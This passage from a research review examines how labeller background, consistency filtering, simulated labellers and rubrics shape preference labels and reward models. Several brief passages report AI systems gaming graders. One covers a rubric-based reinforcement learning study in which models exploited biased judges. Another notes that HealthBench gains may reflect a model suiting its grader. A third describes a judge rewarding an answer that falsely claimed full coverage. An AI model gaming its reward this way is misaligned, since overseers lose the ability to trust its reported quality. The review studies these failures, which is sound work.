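That 4% can still change a label. If ratings follow a bell curve and anything above 50 counts as harmful, 58% of the stricter group would call the answer harmful, compared with 42% of the other group. The majority label from a large pool would therefore depend on which group the pool was drawn from. Low explained variance means that group membership is a poor guide to an individual's rating, but a developer still can't ignore the make-up of the pool, especially for borderline answers.

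In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), people judged whether tweets were sexist, and Black labellers had 5.5 times the odds of white labellers of saying yes. If a white labeller has a 50% chance of flagging a tweet, a comparable Black labeller has an 85% chance, but if the white labeller's chance is 1%, the Black labeller's is only about 5%. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else.

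The same study found that labellers from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of labellers from the comparison region. If the effects of race and region multiply, a Black labeller from Africa would have about a third of the odds of a white labeller from the comparison region. A quota for Black labellers could then make the labels stricter or more lenient, depending on where the developer recruits.

The 92% needs careful reading, because labels can vary between tweets even when labellers all agree that one tweet is sexist and another is not. To explain disagreement, researchers have to look at the variation that remains after accounting for differences between the tweets.

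The data in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough estimate of how far labels depend on who gives them. In the study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot, most of them chosen to be borderline. Features of the requests explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits, such as political views together with experience of online abuse. These figures are about 3% and 9% of the variance that the request features left unexplained. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower harm ratings, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones.

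Even these small figures may be too high, because Li and colleagues' model of traits had no term for how strict each person was in general. If a few strict people happen to share a trait, such a model can attribute their strictness to the trait, and a coincidence like this could easily happen in a sample of 100 people.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two datasets of offensive and hateful comments using a model with a term for each labeller. With this term included, none of the labellers' characteristics had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of one of the datasets had found such effects. The method pulls small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed weak ones.

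Some labeller characteristics still affected ratings of particular kinds of text. For instance, hateful words raised older labellers' offensiveness ratings more than younger labellers'. Comparing the two groups' average ratings across all comments could miss this effect entirely, because the averages would mix comments that contain such words with comments that do not.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that labellers further to the right politically were more likely to mark election posts as hate speech. The correlation was similarly modest, at about 0.14, which corresponds to roughly 2% of the variation in the labels.

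### Past labels predict better than demographics

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested what information about a labeller a model needs to predict their labels. They combined five datasets, including DICES, containing about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people for how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's label from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text and the person's age, gender, race and education; the text and an arbitrary ID number for the person; or the text with both the demographic details and the ID number.

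When the test used new texts labelled by people whose other labels were in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions a little and the labeller's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. The number contains no information about the person, so the model must have learned each person's habits from their other labels. Several labels from one person can therefore reveal more about how people differ than a single label with a detailed profile.

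Demographic information barely helped when the test used labellers the model had never seen. To find out why it had seemed useful before, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people who had a unique combination of traits with people whose combination was common. Nearly all the improvement came from the people with unique combinations. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns how she labels rather than how people like her label.

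The study included only American labellers and four traits, so it did not test the effect of country, religion or politics. The researchers also cite earlier work with the opposite finding, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. Group averages can also differ even when demographics do not help predict individuals' labels, as in the example with a 10-point gap.

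The result is further evidence against relying on demographic quotas to capture a range of opinion when recruiting labellers, though it doesn't bear on the quotas' other uses. A developer who wants varied judgements could give all candidates the same trial items and choose people whose answers differ. This would reverse OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT.

### Labellers who disagree with themselves

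Choosing people for their unusual judgements risks selecting careless labellers, because careless labels are unusual too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels may not record a preference. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

They first looked for people who had given similar items very different scores. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But PRISM's participants rated answers side by side, so a score may also depend on the other answers on the screen.

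Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests in the PluriHarms data that a single researcher had judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, raters on average scored the reworded version about 15 points lower, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

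The paper's results on filtering use another measure. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each labeller $a$ and theme $t$, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings chosen at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that a person rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests.

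The more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was -0.65. Inconsistent labellers therefore tended to be more lenient, rather than varying randomly around the same average as the others.

To see whether this affects labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labellers per request and took a majority vote on whether the request scored above 50. Compared with draws from the full pool, the majority changed for 17 requests when only consistent labellers voted, and for 11 when only inconsistent ones did. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent labellers flips 18.6% of majority labels, but 17 of 150 requests is 11.3%. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Most of the requests were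 also borderline by design, so ordinary data would probably show fewer changes.

### Can filtering narrow the pool?

Filtering out inconsistent labellers may remove a point of view along with the noise, and the paper's data allow a partial test of this. Age, ethnicity, education, income, politics and religion hardly predicted who was inconsistent among 97 labellers, so removing the inconsistent half would probably leave the pool's demographic make-up much as it was.

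Filtering out the inconsistent half would change the pool's opinions, though. The two halves are equal in size and differ by 13.19 points, so keeping only the consistent half raises the average harm rating by about 6.6 points. A correlation of -0.65 also means that inconsistency and leniency share about 42% of their variance. A developer who checked only the demographics after filtering would see a balanced pool and miss that it had become stricter.

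Whether this is a loss depends on why the lenient labellers got high ratios, which the measure cannot show. A high ratio may reflect careful distinctions as well as carelessness, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Within the theme of self-harm, for example, one request seeks help and another seeks a method. A labeller who judges each request by its severity may give these very different scores, and so look less consistent than one who rates every mention of self-harm as dangerous.

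Repeating identical items would be a fairer check, because a person with settled but lenient views should give the same low score twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. Until someone tests that, a developer could report results with and without the filtered labellers, and compare the two pools' average ratings as well as their demographics.

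### Models that play the missing labellers

If a pool has few Black women or few people over 60, a developer might save money by asking a language model to answer as a member of that group. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude descriptions of a labeller's gender, race, age, occupation and education, and used irrelevant details such as a zodiac sign or a house number as a placebo. They found that gender, race and age notably affected ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Such changes are useful only if they bring the model's ratings closer to those of the group described.

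Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness tasks from *Beyond Demographics*. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of a group had given. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two match.

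When given no description of a labeller, the models generally came closest to white and college-educated people, so a model judge with no assigned identity is not a neutral stand-in for the average person. Adding a description helped 10 of the 11 base models, which were trained only to continue text. It made little difference on average for the 12 models tuned to follow instructions, the kind a developer would normally use.

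That average combined gains for some groups with losses for others. Among the tuned models, describing the labeller moved the ratings closer to those of white people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness, where describing the labeller as Black lowered the match with Black labellers by 0.074, and describing the labeller as a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. The second drop is equivalent to moving about 35% of the probability one step further from the real ratings.

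The models seemed to exaggerate differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black labellers rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but describing the labeller as Black raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet describing the labeller as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian labellers rated politeness below average, but describing the labeller as Asian raised the models' ratings.

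Larger models matched people better overall, but they gained no more from the descriptions than smaller ones did. The study covers three tasks in English and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so newer and larger models may do better. A developer would still need real labels from the group to find out, even though the simulation was supposed to replace them.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to when its labels need checking. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that when models gave a text a label no human labeller had chosen, the larger of the four models were more confident than the smaller ones. Three of the four datasets averaged fewer than six labellers per text, so another person might have chosen some of these labels. All four models also matched some demographic groups consistently less well than others.

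*Beyond Demographics* showed that a model predicts a person's labels better when it is trained on their past labels than when it is given a description of them. Such a model could predict how people already in the pool would label more texts. The gains disappeared for labellers the model had not seen, so it cannot supply the views of people who never joined.

### From different labels to different rewards

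A difference in labels does not necessarily change the reward model, partly because preference pairs do not record how strict a labeller is overall. If one person scores every answer 13 points lower than another (about the gap between Ghafouri and colleagues' two halves), both produce the same preference pairs. The gap would matter if the developer instead trained a model to predict whether an answer scores above 50.

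Differences that depend on the content are more likely to survive. If older labellers mark an answer down more for hateful words than younger ones do, the two groups may rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The interactions that Maurer and colleagues found may therefore matter more for a reward model than differences in group averages. PRISM's regional rankings are also relevant because they are based on comparisons between answers that the same person rated.

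Most of the other studies asked people to rate tweets, comments or requests rather than to choose between two chatbot answers, and a labeller's background may affect that choice more or less than it affects ratings. Even where preferences differ, the base model or the candidate answers may keep the reward model from learning the difference. Testing this requires training models on different labels, as Ali and colleagues did with American and German ratings, or changing the candidate answers, as the Community Alignment team did after a survey in five countries.

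## Experiments on rubrics: agreement, accuracy and new errors

Developers may hope that written criteria will make labels depend less on who gives them. Researchers have tested rubrics with people and with model judges, which are language models that grade answers in place of people. Most recent experiments use model judges, and a rubric that helps a language model may not help a person in the same way.

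### People working from a rubric

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two experienced evaluators to pick the better answer in 100 preference pairs. Their choices matched the dataset's preference labels 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics from Gemini, Google's language model. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 100 pairs the margin of error on the 61% is about ten points, so the evaluators may have done little better with Gemini's rubrics than by guessing.

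Everyone in the test used a rubric, so the results show that a rubric's quality matters a great deal, but they don't show that people judge better with a good rubric than without one.

The way Zhang and colleagues made the human rubrics also limits how far the 92% generalises. Two annotators each wrote criteria from the user's request alone, without seeing the candidate answers, so that they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they preferred. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping criteria with consensus support and removing subjective ones, to produce a list of two to ten yes-or-no questions. People reached 92% using criteria that experts could agree on, and might do worse where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

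Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful tweets comes closer to comparing labelling with and without a rubric. People given full guidelines agreed with each other far more than those asked for their own feelings. But it measured agreement rather than accuracy, and there is no established correct answer to whether a borderline tweet is hateful.

A rubric can also change which answers rank highest, even when the same people judge them. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used an existing dataset in which three experts had rated chatbots' answers to 50 instructions. The experts gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and recorded whether it met each requirement in the instruction.

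Huynh and colleagues ranked the answers by overall score and by the share of requirements met, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was about 0.54, which would mean, if there were no ties, that the two rankings put about 77% of pairs in the same order. The experts may have cared about qualities that the requirements left out, or weighted some requirements more heavily than others. Either way, a reward model trained on the verdicts about each requirement would learn somewhat different preferences from one trained on the overall scores.

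### Model judges working from a rubric

Zhang and colleagues also tested model judges on all 1,147 pairs in their dataset. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which five of these judges picked the answer that people preferred.

| Model judge | No rubric | Rubric written by a model | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
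| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than chance because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult pairs. In many of them the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, so a judge that favoured polished answers would often choose wrongly. A rubric would probably help less on ordinary pairs, where the more polished answer is often also the better one.

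Model-written rubrics helped much less than human ones. Five methods of writing rubrics with a language model recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubrics. Some of these extra criteria may be sensible, but others did harm. In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another and "to handle all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to admit that this was impossible and to state which cases it covered. The model's rubric omitted this requirement and instead called for particular software libraries. A judge using it preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover every case.

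Accuracy dropped most on the safety pairs, where judges chose correctly 25% to 39% of the time with model-written rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the human rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric rewarded the chatbot for providing everything the user asked for.

Judges also misapplied good rubrics. One found that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still chose it for its better explanation. An auditor could spot this contradiction in a record of the separate verdicts. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, Gemini was right 83% of the time with human rubrics, nine percentage points below the people's accuracy.

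The gain can be much smaller on other material. In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had researchers compare answers to questions in their own fields. Model judges that chose the better answer without a rubric agreed with these experts 71% of the time. Agreement rose to 74% when the judges also considered how fully each answer covered a rubric. A language model had written the rubric, partly from survey articles. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, so the rubric closed about a quarter of the gap.

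### One overall score or many separate verdicts

Huynh and colleagues found that splitting a judgement into separate criteria did not consistently bring two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, closer to human judgements, even though each question was simpler.

On the 50 instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.54 when both gave overall scores. When both judged each requirement separately, agreement was 0.46 if GPT-4o received the requirements one at a time and 0.17 if it received them all in one prompt. Llama showed the same pattern. When given all the requirements at once, the models tended to answer "yes" to every one.

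Splitting the rubric into separate criteria had mixed results for school essays on three topics. On the topic with a long, complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. On the other two topics, it agreed better on the overall score. Adding context and three sample essays with their scores helped more than splitting did. On one topic, this raised agreement about word choice from 0.45 to 0.55.

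These comparisons are rough because the overall and separate essay ratings came from different datasets with somewhat different criteria. Huynh and colleagues changed only the models' instructions and reused existing human ratings, so their experiment does not show whether rewriting a rubric makes people agree more with each other.

On the instructions, the models' overall scores matched the experts' significantly better where all three experts gave the same score. A model judge is therefore a less reliable substitute for people on items where people disagree, and the choice of labellers matters most on those items.

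### Longer lists of rules

Developers have a reason to give a model judge all their rules at once, since checking 57 rules separately takes 57 times as many requests. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether combining the rules changes the verdicts. They gave six model judges 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. The two methods should give the same result, because an answer that breaks one rule also fails the whole list.

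The results conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but flagged no violation when given all 57. In another case, on Liao and colleagues' project website, a chatbot told a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged this as encouraging illegal behaviour when given the relevant rule alone, but not when given the full list.

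Some of the increase may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time when it checks a single rule, and its errors are independent. The probability that it wrongly reports at least one violation is 4% for two rules, but for 57 it is

$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 0.68$$

This cannot be the whole explanation. Liao and colleagues also had the judges give a verdict on each rule while looking at the full list, and for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, these verdicts differed significantly from those the judge gave when it saw the rule alone. Almost all the changes made the verdicts more lenient. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being warm, but judges also became more lenient about preventing imminent harm.

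Liao and colleagues had no answer key, so the more lenient verdict may sometimes be correct. One rule can properly affect how a judge reads another, as it does in law. But a developer who writes an absolute rule may not realise that a judge will treat it as one consideration among many. Making the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced the conflicts for three of the models and increased them for two. Training a judge to be consistent and rewriting the rules to spell out how they interact both worked better. An audit record should include the criteria and whether the judge saw them together or separately.

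### Why agreement is a poor measure of success

Researchers often report that a rubric made labellers or model judges agree more. Suppose two judges each choose the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

or 68% of pairs. If a new rubric leads them to make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every pair and still be right only 80% of the time. A rubric that told everybody to pick the longer answer would produce near-perfect agreement.

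High agreement among labellers can be a warning sign on questions where people's values differ. If 60% of the public prefers one answer and 40% the other, two people picked at random will agree 52% of the time. Labellers who almost always agree on such a question are either unusually alike or following an instruction that determines the answer.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a gain in agreement between model judges also brings them closer to people. Before running the evaluation, they fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests in a dated protocol. They kept the protocol in their own records rather than an outside registry. They required a rise of at least 0.05 in agreement between judges before they would count it as an effect. The experiment had four steps:

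1. Five model judges from three companies applied each rubric to a small set of items, giving a verdict on every criterion.
2. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the criteria on which the five disagreed most. It saw the judges' reasons but no human ratings.
3. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest.
4. The judges scored new items with the original and rewritten rubrics, and Han and Kim compared the scores with existing human ratings.

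On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the rewriting raised the judges' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria produced almost no gain, so it mattered which criteria the model rewrote. The judges' agreement with the experts did not clearly improve, although a small improvement remains possible (change of -0.007, 95% confidence interval -0.037 to 0.021).

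On the other two datasets, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, the rewriting did not meet the standard for an effect on agreement between judges, and it did not significantly change agreement with people. The medical dataset is a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items.

Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear criterion can be read in several ways. Clearer wording leads the judges to the same reading, but a model that has seen no human ratings cannot know which reading the human raters had in mind. Three of the five judges were Claude models, including the one that rewrote the criteria, so shared habits may also have made it easier for them to agree. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. A developer who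 follows this advice still has to choose whose labels to use.

### When the rubric score becomes the reward

A developer can skip preference pairs and use a model judge's rubric score directly as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained model's answers.

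The best version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains over training on a score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to see where the benefit came from, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on another 1,000.

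| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and the two together added 12. Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones when the model had a good answer to work from. This may help explain why model-written rubrics did so badly in *RubricBench*, where the models wrote them from the request alone.

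GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and graded the final answers, so the HealthBench gains may partly reflect the trained model learning to suit that judge rather than to give better medical advice. The multiple-choice gain is safer evidence because it depends on correct answers, not a judge's opinion. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare rubrics with a reward model trained on people's choices, so the experiment does not show that rubrics work better than preference pairs.

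Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways for a judge to use a rubric. In one, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a formula combined the verdicts. In the other, the judge read the rubric and gave a single score. The single score worked better overall but was less transparent, because it lacked the separate verdicts that let people check a judgement. The researchers leave developers to choose between performance and control depending on the use.

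Training also gives a model many chances to learn which outputs its grader scores highly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave model judges known biases and tracked a second score without the added bias. In most of their training runs, the biased score kept rising while the second score levelled off or fell. They also built a program that searches training logs for the point where this divergence begins. A judge that slightly favours one group's way of writing might cause a similar problem, although Wang and colleagues did not test that kind of bias.

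### Can a rubric stand in for a varied pool?

A clear rubric might make a varied pool unnecessary, because three people could apply it as well as 3,000. *Omni-Reward* (2025), by Jin, Yuan and colleagues, took roughly this approach to build a test set for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three PhD students in computer science did all the labelling in-house. They wrote criteria for each request, and all three then judged which answer was better by each criterion. Jin and colleagues cite detailed protocols and quality checks as safeguards against bias.

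A reward model that receives the criterion along with the answers can accommodate different preferences, because each user can specify, for example, whether they want a brief answer or a thorough one. When Jin and colleagues trained their reward model without examples that included a criterion, its accuracy on the test set fell from 65.4% to 58.7%.

Somebody still has to think of the criteria. Three students can apply "the answer should suit a wheelchair user" fairly well once it is on the list, but they may never think to add it. In the *RubricBench* experiment with people, changing only whether people or a language model wrote the rubric moved accuracy by 31 points. The experiment did not compare rubrics from different groups of people, but CoVal's participants supplied conflicting criteria for the same prompts, which suggests that such rubrics could differ greatly on contested subjects.

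A rubric also does not settle how much each criterion should count. The case for replacing a varied pool with a rubric is therefore strongest when people already agree on the criteria and their importance, and labellers only have to check whether an answer meets them. For other tasks, a varied group could write and weigh the criteria and a smaller group could apply them, as long as the criteria leave little room for interpretation.

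### What disappears when conflicting judgements are dropped

Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their items because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. Dropping items with conflicting preferences makes a dataset look cleaner, but the effect of dropping them depends on why the labellers disagreed.

Suppose 70% of the public would choose answer 1, and a developer keeps a pair only when three randomly chosen labellers all agree. The probability of keeping it is

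$$0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$$

The developer therefore loses 63% of such pairs. The label matches the majority's choice in 93% of the remaining pairs, so the minority's share falls from 30% to 7%. If 95% of the public would choose answer 1, the developer loses only 14% of the pairs.

Now suppose that the public is still split 70–30, but all three labellers come from a group in which 95% choose answer 1. The developer again keeps 86% of the pairs, and the labels barely reveal the public's disagreement. A more varied pool would reveal more of these disputes, but the filter would then remove them. A developer who recruits a varied pool and then drops the conflicts therefore discards much of the disagreement that the pool was meant to capture. The 15% that Jin and colleagues dropped is how often three computer science students disagreed, and the public might disagree far more often.

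Filtering is easier to defend when there is a correct answer. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 1,331 pairs from legal tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as reciting a statute or predicting a defendant's sentence. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics from reference answers, and automatic scoring picked pairs with a clear gap in quality. The benchmark includes a pair only if a human reviewer agreed with the automatic choice. If two people disagree about what a statute says, at least one of them is wrong, and leaving the pair out avoids penalising a correct reward model because of a doubtful label.

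When an item confuses reviewers, asking another expert may be better than dropping it, because such items may also be the hardest for a reward model. The benchmark also includes tasks such as drafting a defence pleading, where two competent lawyers could prefer different arguments. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, reviewers agreed about 80% of the time, so some doubt remains about the labels.

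The case for filtering is much weaker when labellers disagree because of their values. If they disagree about whether an answer on polygyny should mention religion, neither side has misread the facts. A reward model trained without that pair will still score answers on the subject, using whatever it has learned from other pairs and from its base model, so removing the pair does not make the model neutral. Leaving the pair out of a test set hides whether the model favours one side.

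The same kind of selection affects much of the evidence in favour of rubrics. Zhang and colleagues removed subjective criteria, and Yifei and colleagues removed questions whose good answers could vary widely. Their accuracy figures mainly describe tasks on which people are likely to agree, so they are a poor guide to how well a rubric would work on contested ones.

A developer can avoid this loss by keeping disputed pairs and recording how many labellers chose each answer. An expert could then review items with a factual answer, while disputes about values would stay in the data with their vote counts.

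## Training experiments that change the labellers, the candidate answers or the base model

A direct test of a diverse labeller pool would train two reward models on the same prompts and candidate answers, changing only the make-up of the pool, and then measure each model's skew. A direct test of a rubric would change only the rubric. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a version of the first test with labellers simulated by GPT-4, but a limited search found no study that used real people. In the rubric experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and Gunjal and colleagues measured the quality of a chat model's answers, but neither measured skew.

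Researchers have come closest by changing one part of training at a time: the labellers, the candidate answers, the base model or the written rules.

### Tuning models on one group's feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings of a chatbot's answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then tuned models on different groups' ratings. The 1,095 were those left after the researchers recruited through Prolific and removed about a quarter of the recruits, for example for failing attention checks or finishing too quickly. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total.

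The prompts all concerned gender, and every labeller rated answers from the same set of 1,761. Differences between groups therefore could not come from asking about different things, as PRISM's participants had. To vary the answers, the researchers used a model without safety training and gave it either no instruction or one of four: answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality.

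The table shows the statistically significant differences between groups. The last column gives the chance that a member of the other group would agree with the statement if a similar person in the comparison group had a 50% chance of agreeing.

| Statement about the answer | Groups | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is toxic | Men, compared with women | 0.82 | 45% |
| It shows gender stereotypes | Men, compared with women | 0.79 | 44% |
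| It is emotionally aware | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| It is emotionally aware | Black participants, compared with white | 1.44 | 59% |
| It is sensitive and open | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| It is sensitive and open | Black participants, compared with white | 1.58 | 61% |
| It is helpful | People aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

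Ali and colleagues' headline figures, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic", are changes in odds, so they look larger than the differences in the last column. The researchers estimated 70 differences between groups and found seven that were significant, but three or four would appear significant by chance alone. The evidence is weakest for conservatives' higher ratings of emotional awareness and much stronger for Black participants' higher ratings of sensitivity. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

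People also disagreed a good deal with members of their own group. In each of the six groups used for tuning, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

Ali and colleagues then tuned seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on the same number of men's. For emotional awareness, they compared liberals with conservatives and white participants with Black participants.

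They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on accepted and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss as the Bradley–Terry model, but an answer's score is

$$s(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives answer $y$ and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model does. An answer scores well if tuning has made it more likely. The experiment therefore tests whether a group's feedback leaves a mark under the usual loss, but it doesn't show how a separate reward model would score other answers.

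The tuned models differed depending on whose feedback was used. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, graded their answers for emotional awareness and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' feedback, and models tuned on white participants' feedback scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. Models tuned on women's feedback scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Tuning on a group's ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity, and tuning on its toxicity ratings had none on emotional awareness.

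In all three comparisons, the model trained on ratings from the group that judged the original answers more harshly scored better. Women rated more answers as toxic than men did, and models trained on their ratings wrote less toxic answers. Liberals and white participants rated fewer answers as emotionally aware, and models trained on their ratings scored higher on emotional awareness. This is possibly because a stricter group rejects more answers, which gives the model more examples of what to avoid. That strictness would not show if participants chose between two answers, but it can affect the training data when researchers build pairs from ratings of single answers, as they did here.

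### What the gaps do and do not measure

Each of these gaps is between a pool drawn entirely from one group and a pool drawn entirely from another. Real changes in recruitment are smaller. If a developer raised the share of Black labellers from 10% to 30% and the effect grew in proportion, the emotional awareness score would move by about one point. The effect may not be proportional, because a majority vote can flip when a group's share passes one half.

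The grades also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers, and GPT-4o-mini's grades agreed with theirs 85% of the time, but the experts were also applying their own standard. Black participants might not agree that models tuned on white participants' feedback were more emotionally aware. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models with no assigned identity tend to match white and college-educated people best, so a model grader could favour models tuned on those people's feedback. The tuning study did not ask members of each group which of the tuned models they preferred, which would have been a better test.

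The results may not apply to other topics, because men and women, or liberals and conservatives, could be expected to differ in their views on gender. The pool also had only 46 participants over 60, and only 208 who placed themselves on the conservative side, compared with 587 on the liberal side.

### Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote

How Ali and colleagues processed the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. They trained models on all the raters' toxicity ratings in five ways and compared these models with the untuned ones.

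| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The difference, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between models tuned on women's feedback and those tuned on men's.

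Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting suppresses. The result for averaging complicates this, because averaging also reduces each answer to one label and hides who disagreed, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. This result also suggests that having more training labels is not the main reason keeping every rating helps.

Majority voting may have done badly because each answer had only about three raters using a five-point scale, so there was often no majority. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, three raters would all give different ratings 48% of the time. The researchers broke ties at random, which made majority voting more like picking one person's rating, and the two methods had similar results. Averaging reflects all three ratings even when they differ. Majority voting might lose less information with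 two options and ten raters.

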